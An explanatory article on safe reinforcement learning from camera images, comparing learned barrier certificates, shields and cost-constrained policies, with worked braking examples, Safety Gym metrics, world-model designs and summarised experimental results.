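# Learned safety certificates for reinforcement learning from images, compared with shielding

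## Three ways to keep an agent safe when it sees only images

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent picks an action, the environment changes in response, and the agent receives an observation and a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the expected sum of rewards. The method has produced superhuman Go programs and controllers for complicated robots, but it doesn't guarantee safety. An agent has to try actions to find out what they do, and some of them cause harm. A fully trained agent still maximises reward, so it may risk an occasional crash if doing so earns more reward overall.

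Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to prevent that harm. Much of it assumes that the agent has exact numbers for its own position and speed and for every obstacle nearby. A robot that steers by camera has to infer from images alone whether an action is safe. Researchers handle this in three main ways. They can train a safety certificate, a function that marks the situations from which the agent can still avoid failure. They can install a shield, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the agent runs. Or they can train a constrained policy, whose expected total of violations stays below a chosen limit.

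### Failure and recoverability

The state of a system is everything about its physical situation that determines what can happen next. The observation is the information the agent receives about that state, here mainly camera images. The environment is partially observable when the observation leaves out something that matters.

To rule out accidents, a designer first has to specify which states count as accidents, such as a car having hit a wall or the contents of a bag having spilled onto a table. These states form the failure set. A robot can be outside the failure set and still be unable to avoid entering it. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of run-time safety methods for robots, gives the example of a drone that has not yet hit anything but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The designer therefore has to keep the robot in the recoverable set, the states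 from which some sequence of actions avoids failure forever. It is easy to find a small part of this set, since a robot that never moves will never collide, but hard to find a part large enough for the robot to do its work.

A car approaching a wall shows the difference in numbers. It is 10 m from the wall, travels at 8 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s² at most. Its stopping distance is v²/(2·4), which comes to 8 m, so full braking would leave it 2 m short of the wall. Call this spare distance the braking margin:

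braking margin = distance − v²/(2·4)

If the car coasts for half a second, it covers 4 m and keeps its speed. The distance is now 6 m and the stopping distance is still 8 m, so the braking margin is −2 m. The car has not crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid a crash, because even full braking from there ends in a collision at 4 m/s. If the car instead brakes fully for that half second, it slows to 6 m/s, the distance is 6.5 m, and the braking margin is still 2 m.

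The example contains two functions that are easy to confuse. The plain distance to the wall is a margin function, which is negative exactly when failure has occurred. After the half second of coasting, it is 6 m, well above zero. The braking margin is a safety value function, which gives the smallest distance to the wall that the car would reach from now on if it behaved as safely as possible. Full braking is that safest behaviour. It is also the car's backup policy, the policy that takes over when a safety check rejects a proposed action.

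### Certificates, shields and cost limits

A certificate is a function of the state whose sign and rate of change show that the system can stay out of the failure set. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, survey the kinds in use. The kind that concerns safety is the barrier function, positive on safe states and negative on unsafe ones. (Their survey uses the opposite signs.) For a system that moves in steps, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, state the central condition as follows. In every state there must be an action for which

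B(next) ≥ α·B(now), with α at least 0 and below 1.

Suppose α is one half and B starts at 2. After one step B is at least 1, after two at least 0.5, and after three at least 0.25. B may shrink towards zero but never crosses it, and because no failure state has a positive B, the system never fails. This argument uses the inequality only where B is positive or zero. The full definition also applies it where B is negative, which would require the system to move back towards safety, and a car that can no longer stop has no action that does this. Nakamura and colleagues note that recent work therefore drops the requirement outside the safe set. The car's braking margin satisfies this relaxed condition, since full braking keeps the margin constant.

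A formula from school physics gives the certificate for the car. Most systems have no such known formula, and Dawson and colleagues write that designing a certificate by hand takes a good deal of intuition and luck. Researchers are therefore interested in neural networks that learn one from data. A learned certificate is valid only if the inequality holds throughout the region it marks as safe, and training on samples does not prove that it does.

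A shield enforces safety at run time. Classical shields are built from a symbolic model of the environment and a formal safety property. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an introductory article, describes two kinds. A post-shield sits between the agent and the environment and overwrites unsafe actions, while a pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. If the model is deterministic and correct, the agent never violates the property, during training or afterwards. With a probabilistic model, the shield keeps the risk of each action below a threshold. According to the article, a shield can keep the system out of a state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. For the car, if the camera system reports 10 m when the true distance is 7 m, the braking margin appears to be 2 m when it is really −1 m, and even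 a flawless shield will let the car drive on until it is too late.

A certificate used at run time acts as a shield. The system computes B for the state that a proposed action would lead to and changes the action if the inequality fails. Control engineers call such a component a safety filter, and Hsu and colleagues treat barrier functions, reachability analysis and several other techniques as safety filters. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) does the same for three methods with separate histories, among them a barrier method and a shielding method, and compares them by the states in which each leaves the agent's action unchanged. A certificate can also be used only in training, as a penalty that pushes the policy towards safe behaviour, and then no component checks the policy once it is running. So whether a method is called a "barrier" or a "shield" matters less than where its safety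 knowledge came from, what it enforces at run time, and which errors would make it fail.

A constrained policy is trained in a constrained Markov decision process, where the agent maximises reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the designer sets the fine too low in advance, the car can earn more by driving recklessly. With a constraint, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

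This is a different kind of requirement from "never hit anything". Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set the two side by side. A cost limit bounds an average over whole episodes:

E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

(many versions also discount later costs), while a state-wise constraint bounds every single step:

cₜ ≤ w for every t.

Their example of the second kind is a robot holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. A good average over many glasses does not make up for breaking one. The two requirements are equivalent when d is zero and costs are never negative, because the expected total cost can then be zero only if violations have probability zero. For this reason, *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the tolerance of its comparison methods to zero, though most work uses a larger number.

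### Three responses to a proposal to coast

The car from the earlier example is at 10 m and 8 m/s, and its policy proposes coasting for the next half second. The table shows where the car would end up with different levels of braking.

| Braking for half a second | Distance | Speed | Braking margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (coasting) | 6.0 m | 8.0 m/s | −2 m |
| 1.9 m/s² | 6.2 m | 7.1 m/s | about 0 m |
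| 2.9 m/s² | 6.4 m | 6.5 m/s | about 1 m |
| 4.0 m/s² | 6.5 m | 6.0 m/s | 2 m |

A switching filter either leaves an action unchanged or replaces it entirely with the backup policy's action. Coasting would make the braking margin negative, so the filter replaces it with full braking at 4 m/s².

A barrier filter makes the smallest change to the policy's proposed action that satisfies the inequality. With α at one half, the braking margin may fall from 2 m to no less than 1 m, which requires braking at about 2.9 m/s². If the policy keeps proposing to coast, the filter applies about 3.3 m/s² in the next half second and 3.5 m/s² in the one after, so the car brakes harder as it nears the wall. α sets how early this begins. At α = 0, the car could brake at 1.9 m/s² now but would have no margin left afterwards; at α = 0.9, it would need 3.8 m/s².

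The barrier filter is gentler here, but it also intervenes sooner. If the policy had proposed braking at 2 m/s², the switching filter would have allowed it, because the braking margin stays just above zero, but the barrier filter would still have raised the braking to 2.9 m/s². On real hardware, this difference can determine whether the robot completes its task. Nakamura and colleagues had a robot arm lift an open bag of sweets, guided by camera images. Neither kind of filter allowed a spill in 60 trials. The arm completed the lift in 38% of trials with the switching filter, stalling in most of the others, and in 80% with their barrier filter.

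The constrained policy has no filter, so if it proposes to coast, the car coasts. Training has made such proposals rare on average, and how rare depends on the limit. A common setting is a limit of 25, with episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost of 1 for each step in violation. A policy meets this limit if it spends 25 steps of every episode in violation, or if it has no violations in 39 episodes and spends the whole of the fortieth in violation, since the average cost per episode is 25 in both cases. Either policy might be acceptable if a violation is a brief excursion over a line, but neither is acceptable if it is a crash into a wall.

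### What 64 by 64 pixels take away

The calculations in the car example required knowing the state, the law of motion and a formula for failure. An agent that sees only 64-by-64-pixel colour images receives 12,288 numbers per frame, none of which is a distance or a speed.

A single frame does not determine the state. A second car at the same 10 m, travelling at 10 m/s, has a stopping distance of 12.5 m. Its braking margin is therefore −2.5 m and it will crash whatever it does, yet its camera delivers the same picture as the first car's. To tell the two apart, an agent has to combine several frames or, more generally, keep what Hsu and colleagues call an information state, a running summary of everything observed so far. A forward-facing camera also misses whatever is beside and behind the robot, and processing cannot recover an object that never entered the view. Formal theory offers limited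 help. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that computing policies under partial observability is hard and in some cases undecidable, though one can sometimes build a shield that errs on the side of blocking too much.

The dynamics are also unknown. The filters above could predict where coasting would lead because a braking car follows a simple equation of motion, but no comparable equation predicts the next camera image from the current one. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023) add in *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations* that control theory usually assumes smooth motion, while robots bump into and push objects.

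Finally, there may be no formula for the failure set. A distance below zero defines a crash, but nobody can write down every arrangement of sweets and bag that counts as a spill. People can, however, look at a picture and say whether a spill has happened. Nakamura and colleagues rely on such yes-or-no labels because they are far easier to give than frame-by-frame estimates of how close the robot is to failing. They assume that failure is visible in the image. The labels are also a poorer signal than the distance to the wall, which falls steadily as the car approaches, because a label changes only once the failure has happened.

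Most image-based methods learn the missing pieces, typically with a world model, a network that compresses images into a short vector and predicts how the vector changes with each action. The certificate or shield then uses the vector in place of the state. Constrained policies need fewer components, since training requires only a cost signal. But Zhan and colleagues observe that methods without a learned model need a great deal of experience when the input is an image, and an agent that is still learning what a hazard looks like gathers much of that experience in hazardous situations.

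### Safety Gym and its two cost measures

Many of the experiments on this problem use Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released through OpenAI in 2019 with the paper *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A robot moves through a cluttered area and has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target. The robot is Point, which turns and drives on a flat plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; or the four-legged Doggo. The clutter includes hazards (circles on the ground that the robot must not enter), fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route. By default, the cost is 1 for a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise.

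Names such as PointGoal1 combine robot, task and difficulty. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation page *Goal* lists eight hazards and one vase for level 1 of that task, and ten of each for level 2. Ray and colleagues recommend six tasks, called SG6, for groups with limited computing power. Their robots sense objects through a simulated lidar that reports each kind of object separately, which is a far more convenient input than an image. Zhan and colleagues ran the same six tasks with 64 by 64 images from the robot's own viewpoint, and they consider zero violations fundamentally hard to achieve with a single front camera in an unknown environment. Agents do not behave safely on these tasks by default. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor suite, an agent trained without any constraint on the PointButton1 task incurred about six times the permitted cost.

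Hazards in these Safety Gym tasks have no physical effect. A robot can drive into one, incur a penalty and drive out again, which the car at the wall cannot do. Adding up violations therefore makes more sense here than it would for collisions on a road, but low totals do not show that a method can prevent an irreversible failure.

Two totals recur in the results. Cost return is the average number of violations per episode:

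cost return = (sum of all costs over N episodes) / N

It describes how a policy behaves at a given point, usually at the end of training. Cost regret, which Ray and colleagues call the cost rate, covers the whole of training:

cost regret = (sum of all costs during training) / (number of training steps)

With a limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a training run that complied on average has a cost regret of at most 0.025. An agent can exceed this and still finish with a cost return within the limit. Suppose it violates the constraint on 50,000 of its first million steps and ends with a policy that averages ten violations per episode. Its cost return of 10 is well inside the limit, but its cost regret of 0.05 is twice the maximum for a compliant run. Cost return may be all that matters for a robot that trains in a simulator, but cost regret also matters for one that learns among people,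 because it measures how often the robot endangered someone during training.

Ray and colleagues concede that cost regret can miss unsafe behavior. A bad beginning may have little effect on the score of a long run, and a run that alternates between safe and reckless episodes can score the same as a steady one. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) adds that an agent may learn to keep its cost low by ending episodes early, in environments that allow this. The paper proposes a measure based on the longest sequence of consecutive violating steps. On a circle-running task, the algorithm TRPO-Lag had about half the cost regret of SAC-Lag (0.17 against 0.33) but scored worse on the new measure at all three settings reported.

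## Learning a state and a failure label from camera images

In the example of the car and the wall, the state was known and a formula defined failure. Most image-based certificates and shields start by learning substitutes for both. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses three networks for this. An encoder turns camera images into a latent state, a vector that stands in for the physical state. A transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A small classifier maps a latent state to a number ℓ, which should be negative exactly when failure has occurred. The encoder and transition model together are the world model, and ℓ is a learned margin function.

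When the policy proposes an action, the transition model predicts the latent state that would follow, and the safety filter checks that prediction before the robot moves. After the robot acts, the encoder uses the new image to correct the prediction.

### The recurrent state-space model

A single image cannot reveal the car's speed, so the latent state has to carry information over from earlier images. The recurrent state-space model (RSSM) does this with a memory. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced it as part of PlaNet, an agent that plans from 64 by 64 images. Its latent state has two parts, a deterministic memory h and a stochastic part z:

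hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, oₜ) when there is an image oₜ

ẑₜ ~ p(z | hₜ) when there is none

The first line updates the memory from the previous latent state and action a. In the other two, a network outputs a probability distribution and the model samples from it. Only the encoder q, not the predictor p, uses the image. To predict several steps ahead, the model applies the first and third lines repeatedly. For the car, h can retain how the wall looked a moment ago, which is enough to work out the speed, and z can represent what the past does not determine, such as whether a pedestrian is about to step out.

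PlaNet's world model has a stochastic part and a deterministic part. A purely stochastic model has trouble retaining information over many steps, while a purely deterministic one can represent only a single future and has errors that a planner easily exploits. In tests that removed each part in turn, both parts helped on all six simulated control tasks, and the agent did not learn at all without the stochastic part. On most of the tasks, PlaNet with both parts came close after 1,000 episodes to the scores that D4PG, an algorithm without a world model, reached after 100,000.

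### The training loss, term by term

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, present a later version, DreamerV3, which several of the safety methods build on. Its world model minimises the following sum over all time steps:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q(z | hₜ, oₜ)) ‖ p(z | hₜ) ])

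L_rep = max(1, KL[ q(z | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ sg(p(z | hₜ)) ])

The prediction loss L_pred measures how well the latent state retains the information needed to reconstruct the observed data. Separate networks use h and z to reconstruct the image oₜ, the reward rₜ and a flag cₜ for whether the episode continues. The image term is in effect a squared error between the real and reconstructed images.

The other two terms compare the encoder's distribution with the predictor's. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that the enclosed part is treated as fixed during training. L_dyn moves the predictor towards the encoder, which has access to the image. L_rep moves the encoder towards latents that are easier to predict, at a tenth of the strength. Unrestrained, these terms could make z perfectly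 predictable by removing all information from it. The max(1, …) prevents this by holding both terms constant once the divergence falls below 1 nat, about 1.44 bits. If the divergence is 3, the terms add 3 + 0.3 = 3.3 to the loss and training reduces it. At 0.7 they add a constant 1.1, and only the prediction loss still affects training.

None of these terms involves safety. The encoder keeps what helps it reconstruct pixels and predict reward, so it can lose information about a hazard that helps with neither. Researchers still use the RSSM, though some have replaced the image reconstruction term. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with two such variants. One, R2-Dreamer, matches the latent state to the encoder's summary of the current image instead of reconstructing the image.

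### DINO-WM: predicting the features of a pre-trained vision model

The other common design does not train an encoder at all. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, take DINOv2, a vision model that other researchers had already trained on a large collection of images, and freeze it. DINOv2 divides an image into patches and describes each patch by a vector. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, reads these vectors for the last H frames together with the actions and predicts the vectors for the next frame. The loss has one term:

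L = ‖ predicted features of frame t+1 − DINOv2 features of frame t+1 ‖²

Because DINOv2 stays fixed, the target cannot become trivial, so the model doesn't need a restraint like DreamerV3's. An optional decoder turns features back into pictures so that people can see what the model predicts. Zhou and colleagues found that letting the decoder's error influence the predictor made planning worse.

The researchers trained several world models on the same recordings, without rewards, and used each to plan towards a goal image. DINO-WM and DreamerV3 steered through a simple maze in 98% and 100% of trials, but at pushing a T-shaped block into position, DINO-WM succeeded in 90% of trials and DreamerV3 in 30%. When the researchers replaced DINO's patch features with its single summary vector for the whole image, DINO-WM's success at pushing fell to 44%.

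Keeping the patches makes the latent state large. In the bag-lifting experiments of Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, each 256 by 256 colour image became 256 vectors of 384 numbers. That is 98,304 numbers, half as many as in the image itself. Their RSSM for a simpler driving task used 544 numbers. DINO-WM also has a short memory. With H = 3 and 15 frames per second, the oldest frame is about an eighth of a second older than the newest. That is long enough to estimate a speed, but the frames don't show an object that left the view a second ago.

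### Where the failure labels come from

To train the classifier, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy sort images into safe and failed and minimise

L = average over safe images of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + average over failed images of max(0, δ + ℓ(z))

Suppose δ is 1. A safe image with a score of 0.3 adds a penalty of 0.7, and one with a score of 1.5 adds nothing. An image of a failure with a score of 0.3 is on the wrong side of zero and adds 1.3. If δ were 0, the classifier could avoid every penalty by giving every image a score of zero. Averaging the two groups separately gives failures as much weight as safe images, even when failures are rare in the data.

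In simulation, failures can be labeled automatically. For a task in which a robot arm lifts a green block from between two red ones, the simulator marked a failure whenever a red block leaned to within 1 radian of the table. The arm could touch and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that every observation comes with labels such as "collision" or "red light", which they combine in a logical formula. They test on Atari games, where one screen image can correspond to many states of the game's memory. Because the labels describe the state, two identical images can have different labels, and a classifier that sees only the current image must get one of them wrong.

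A real robot needs sensors or people to supply the labels. For the bag of sweets, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy recorded 1,300 trajectories (1,000 random movements, 150 clean lifts and 150 lifts that spilled) and marked the visible spills by hand. The data had to include spills because the filter can guard only against outcomes that the world model can predict. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tries to save people this work with vision-language models, which process images and text together. The user names objects to leave undisturbed, and the vision-language model either judges failure itself or produces rough labels for training a classifier. The test set has 5,000 manipulation trajectories, and 88.6% of them contain at least one violation, so a model that always answered "violation" would be right about that share of the trajectories.

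### Why a label for one image does not measure nearness

In one recorded sequence from the block-lifting task, the red blocks begin to tip at step 14 and have fallen by step 28. The failure classifier correctly flags a failure only at step 28, since no block has fallen before then, but the fall was already unavoidable at step 14. A filter that waited for ℓ to turn negative would act 14 steps too late.

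The loss explains why ℓ gives no useful warning. A safe image that scores above δ adds no penalty, so training does not push ℓ to score a car 10 m from the wall higher than one 1 m away. Nakamura and colleagues found in their work on barrier functions that such a margin function jumps almost like a step at the edge of the failure set. A certificate computed from a smooth margin function was better at separating safer actions from riskier ones.

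*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) smooths the classifier's output ℓ by replacing it with tanh(0.1·ℓ), which compresses large scores. This makes later training easier but leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it adds no information about distance.

Another option is to label each state with the number of steps until the next safety violation. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) computes these labels after each episode ends. States with no later violation get the maximum value, which is 80 steps in the paper's Safety Gym tasks. A network learns to predict the distribution of this number, and the policy receives the prediction as an extra input.

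These labels measure how near a failure is, but they depend on how the agent behaved. If earlier versions of the policy always coasted, the car at 10 m and 8 m/s gets a label of 1.25 seconds to impact, although full braking would prevent the crash. The labels can also understate danger. Mani and colleagues describe a long single-track path that ends in an unsafe state. An agent at the start of the path is already in serious danger, but the network rates its position as low-risk because the violation is many steps away.

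The designer also has to decide where the labels enter training. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) distinguishes three designs: a classifier on top of a frozen world model, labels added to the world model's own loss, and a separate encoder trained on the labels alone. In the first, the labels cannot influence what the latent state contains. In the second, they push the encoder to keep safety information, but the planner has to share a latent state partly trained for another purpose. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy trained the classifier together with the world model in simulation, but for the real arm they trained it after the world model, on frozen DINOv2 features.

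### Lidar, depth and colour images on the same task

Mani and colleagues measured how much harder learning becomes when an agent works from images. They trained agents on PointGoal1 with CPO (constrained policy optimisation), an algorithm that maximises reward under a cost limit, here 10 violations per episode. The agents differed in their sensor and in whether they received the steps-to-violation prediction. The violation columns show the paper's cost rate, which is total cost during training divided by training steps (the same ratio as cost regret), multiplied by 1,000.

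| Sensor | Reward, CPO alone | Reward, with prediction | Violations, CPO alone | Violations, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 6.45 ± 2.91 | 11.63 ± 2.28 | 16.1 ± 1.2 | 14.9 ± 0.3 |
| Depth images | 3.78 ± 2.41 | 9.44 ± 3.86 | 19.1 ± 4.8 | 16.6 ± 1.0 |
| Colour images | 2.54 ± 1.84 | 8.13 ± 4.46 | 20.0 ± 3.3 | 17.0 ± 3.7 |

The plain agent earned about 60% less reward and committed about a quarter more violations with colour images than with lidar. The difference between depth and colour images is small compared with the spread of the results. Mani and colleagues think performance probably declines because it is hard to learn a good representation from high-dimensional input. The field of view may also contribute, since Safety Gym's lidar covers all directions and a camera on the robot does not.

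The prediction helped most where the input was hardest to interpret. It multiplied reward by 1.8 with lidar and by 3.2 with colour images, so the camera agent with the prediction received more reward than the lidar agent without it. Safety improved less. Violations fell by 7% with lidar, 13% with depth and 15% with colour. The paper reports reductions of 20%, 27% and 30%, which match the fall in how far violations exceeded the limit of 10. Every agent still exceeded that limit on average over training.

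### Which pre-trained vision model makes the best filter

A robot can use a pre-trained encoder such as DINOv2 instead of learning to process images from scratch, so the choice of encoder may affect safety. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, compared five: VC-1, R3M, ResNet-50, and DINOv2 in two forms, with all patch vectors (DINO) or with one summary vector per image (DINO-CLS). They tested each encoder both with its weights frozen and with its weights fine-tuned while the filter trained. For comparison, they added an encoder trained along with the world model and another, "Scratch", trained only on the safety task.

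Each encoder was tested in a switching filter on three simulated tasks. A humanoid robot had to put an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl, a car seen from above had to avoid two obstacles, and the Car robot in Safety-Gymnasium had to reach a goal past hazards (CarGoal). Every filter ran for 50 episodes from the same starting positions. The table shows selected results, with the average number of steps in failure per episode followed by the share of episodes in which the robot completed its task.

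| Filter | Apple in bowl | Car from above | CarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4.98 / 36% | 8.18 / 98% | 61.1 / 100% |
| DINO-CLS, frozen | 1.28 / 34% | 4.96 / 98% | 48.6 / 44% |
| DINO-CLS, fine-tuned | 0.42 / 44% | 0.60 / 98% | 30.7 / 26% |
| R3M, frozen | 1.88 / 38% | 8.44 / 98% | 73.4 / 86% |
| VC-1, fine-tuned | 1.74 / 0% | 7.26 / 98% | 19.4 / 24% |
| Scratch | 2.82 / 2% | 5.96 / 98% | 36.0 / 28% |

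Fine-tuning reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons, and fine-tuned DINO-CLS did well throughout. But on CarGoal, the robot reached its goal in at most 32% of episodes with any fine-tuned filter, compared with 100% without a filter, so part of the safety gain came from robots failing to complete the task. On the overhead car task, filters using four of the six frozen encoders led to more violations than using no filter. Fine-tuned DINO was among the best encoders for recognising failures, yet it never produced the safest filter.

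DINO-CLS generally beat the full set of patches, the reverse of what Zhou and colleagues found for planning. The patches were better for prediction, but Tabbara and colleagues suggest that the patch representation, with about 75,000 numbers, is too large for learning a safety value function. On the apple task, they also tried filters that used the world model to predict the next latent state and then judged that state. With frozen encoders, these filters had 1.86 violations per episode with DINO and 8.14 with R3M. When the filter judged the proposed action directly, there were 3.52 with DINO and 1.88 with R3M.

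After fine-tuning, the designer has to choose between these two versions, because fine-tuning changes the latent states on which the world model was trained. The designer can either retrain the world model, which took one to two days per encoder and task, or use a filter that evaluates actions directly. The second option was possible here because the robots' own sensors measured speeds wherever a single image could not show them. A robot without such sensors could combine several frames or use an RSSM, but with an RSSM the filter would need the world model at every step to update the memory.

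## Barrier functions trained together with the policy

An agent can tell from a latent state and a failure label whether it has failed, but not which action would keep it safe. A barrier function can identify such an action, provided the policy satisfies the function's inequality, so several groups train the barrier and the policy together. Researchers first did this with agents that receive the exact state.

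### Zero violations when the state is known

Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, set out to train an agent without a single violation. They argue that cost-limit methods cannot do this, because those methods learn what is unsafe by comparing safe episodes with unsafe ones. Their own algorithm, CRABS, starts from a policy that is safe but earns almost no reward. The designer specifies the unsafe states, and a network learns a function h with three properties:

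- h is at least zero at the starting state.
- h is negative in every unsafe state.
- Wherever h is at least zero, it is still at least zero one step later, for every next state that a set of learned dynamics models predicts.

An agent that follows the policy can then never reach an unsafe state, as long as the predictions include the true next state. Luo and Ma build the first two properties into the formula:

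h(s) = 1 − softplus(f(s) − f(s₀)) − U(s), where softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ)

Here f is the network, s₀ is the starting state, and U is a hand-written function that is about 0 on safe states and above 1 on unsafe ones. At s₀, h is about 1 − ln 2, or 0.31, regardless of the network's weights. On unsafe states, h is always negative because softplus is never below zero. Training therefore only has to enforce the third property. The algorithm searches the certified region for states whose predicted successors have the lowest h and adjusts the network at those states.

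To explore, the agent samples several actions and takes one whose predicted successor states all stay in the certified region. If none of the sampled actions qualifies, the certified policy acts instead. Luo and Ma point out that shielding methods use the same procedure. The data collected during exploration improve the dynamics models, which lets the certified region grow.

CRABS had no violations on four pendulum and cart-pole tasks, each with a state of two to four numbers. The comparison methods needed at least 80 unsafe episodes even on a simple pendulum. When Luo and Ma replaced the learned certificate with one they wrote by hand, the agent earned little reward and committed many violations. Luo and Ma don't claim a formal guarantee, since the search can miss the worst state and the models can all be wrong.

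Much of what CRABS relies on is lost when the agent observes images instead of the state. Luo and Ma found it harder to learn accurate dynamics as the number of state variables grew, and left high-dimensional states as an open problem. A designer also cannot write U without access to the state, so the agent has to learn from examples which images show a violation. Unless someone else supplies those examples, the agent has to commit violations to get them, and Luo and Ma's objection to cost-limit methods then applies to barrier methods too.

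### Three conditions on the latent state

Zhan and colleagues accept some violations and try to keep them few. They use an RSSM as their world model and add a network that predicts from the latent state whether a violation is occurring. The prediction error is part of the world model's loss. The labels come from a violation detector, which might combine several sensors. They assume this detector is available during training, but the finished policy needs only images.

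The barrier B has to satisfy three conditions:

B(z) > 0 if the network labels z safe

B(z) < 0 if the network labels z unsafe

B(z′) − B(z) + k(B(z′)) > 0 at every step

In the third condition, z′ is the expected next latent state under the current policy, and k is an increasing function with k(0) = 0. If k multiplies its input by a constant c, the condition becomes B(z′) > B(z)/(1 + c). This is the barrier inequality from the car example, with α = 1/(1 + c). For c = 1, B(z′) must be more than half of B(z). Zhan and colleagues also apply the condition where B is negative. This is workable in Safety Gym because a robot can leave a hazard after entering it.

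Each condition becomes a hinge loss of the same form as the failure classifier's, with a small margin η:

L_safe = max(0, η − B(z))

L_unsafe = max(0, η + B(z))

L_step = max(0, η − [B(z′) − B(z) + k(B(z′))])

Training alternates between the real environment and the world model. The world model first learns from recorded episodes. The current policy then acts inside it for a fixed number of steps, starting from recorded situations, which produces imagined trajectories with predicted rewards and safety labels. A single update changes both the policy and the barrier to reduce

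L = −(expected reward) + β₁·L_safe + β₂·L_step + β₃·L_unsafe,

where the β are fixed weights. Finally, the agent collects another real episode, with some random noise added to its actions. B serves only as a training penalty, whereas CRABS also uses h to block actions.

### The losses for one imagined trajectory

In this example, η = 0.1, c = 1 and all weights equal 1. The policy's imagined rollout has three latent states, the last in a hazard.

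| Latent state | Label | B | Label loss | Loss for the step to the next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | safe | 0.8 | 0 | max(0, 0.1 − [2·0.5 − 0.8]) = 0 |
| z₂ | safe | 0.5 | 0 | max(0, 0.1 − [2·(−0.05) − 0.5]) = 0.7 |
| z₃ | unsafe | −0.05 | 0.05 | none |

The barrier has the right sign in all three states, but the total loss is 0.75, and nearly all of it comes from the step into the hazard. The policy can remove this loss by choosing a different action at z₂. If that action leads to a safe state with B = 0.4, every loss term is zero.

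Suppose instead that no action at z₂ avoids the hazard. Giving z₂ a barrier value of −0.2 would indicate the danger earlier and remove the loss of 0.7. But z₂ is still labeled "safe", so its negative value incurs a loss of 0.3, and the loss for the step from z₁ to z₂ becomes 1.3. The total loss rises to 1.65.

This is a flaw in the conditions themselves. The labels count every state outside the failure set as safe, including states from which failure is unavoidable. The car 6 m from the wall at 8 m/s has not crashed, so B must be positive there. But the car will crash whatever it does, so B must at some point drop from positive to negative in one step, which the third condition forbids. A fast car has many more states where failure is unavoidable than a slow robot does. Luo and Ma avoid the conflict by fixing the sign of h only at the start and on unsafe states. Nakamura and colleagues avoid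 it by deriving their barrier from a safety value function, which separates recoverable states from the rest.

### Results on six Safety Gym tasks

Zhan and colleagues trained their camera-based agent on the six SG6 tasks for one million steps, or two million for DoggoGoal1. They compared it mainly with LAMBDA and Safe-SLAC, which also learn a world model from images but train the policy under a cost limit.

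The barrier method had a lower cost return than both on every task. It also had a lower cost regret on every task except PointGoal2, so on most tasks the agent was safer during training as well as at the end. Zhan and colleagues attribute the fast decline in violations to the world model, which soon learns to recognise most unsafe latent states.

Zhan and colleagues also compared the barrier method with three model-free algorithms, CPO, PPO-L and TRPO-L, which trained for ten million steps (50 million on DoggoGoal1). On most tasks the barrier method ended with the lowest cost return of any method, with at most a tenth as much experience as the model-free algorithms. Its reward was usually similar or higher. The exception was PointPush1, where the model-free algorithms got higher reward than every method with a world model. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the box blocks much of the camera's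 view while the robot pushes it, which makes the world model inaccurate.

The experiment compares whole algorithms, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the barrier. Part of the difference in cost return may also come from the methods' different targets. An agent with a cost limit above zero has no incentive to reduce its cost below that limit, while the barrier loss penalises every predicted violation.

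### Why the barrier gives no guarantee

Zhan and colleagues call B "barrier-like" and claim no formal guarantee. One reason is that their definition covers only the expected next latent state. Suppose B(z) = z and the next latent state is equally likely to be 2 or −1, depending on whether a pedestrian steps out. The expected state is 0.5, so B is positive there, even though half the outcomes are unsafe. In practice, Zhan and colleagues train on states sampled around the mean, because the world model reconstructs images poorly without this randomness. Sampling includes some of the unsafe outcomes in training but cannot rule them all out.

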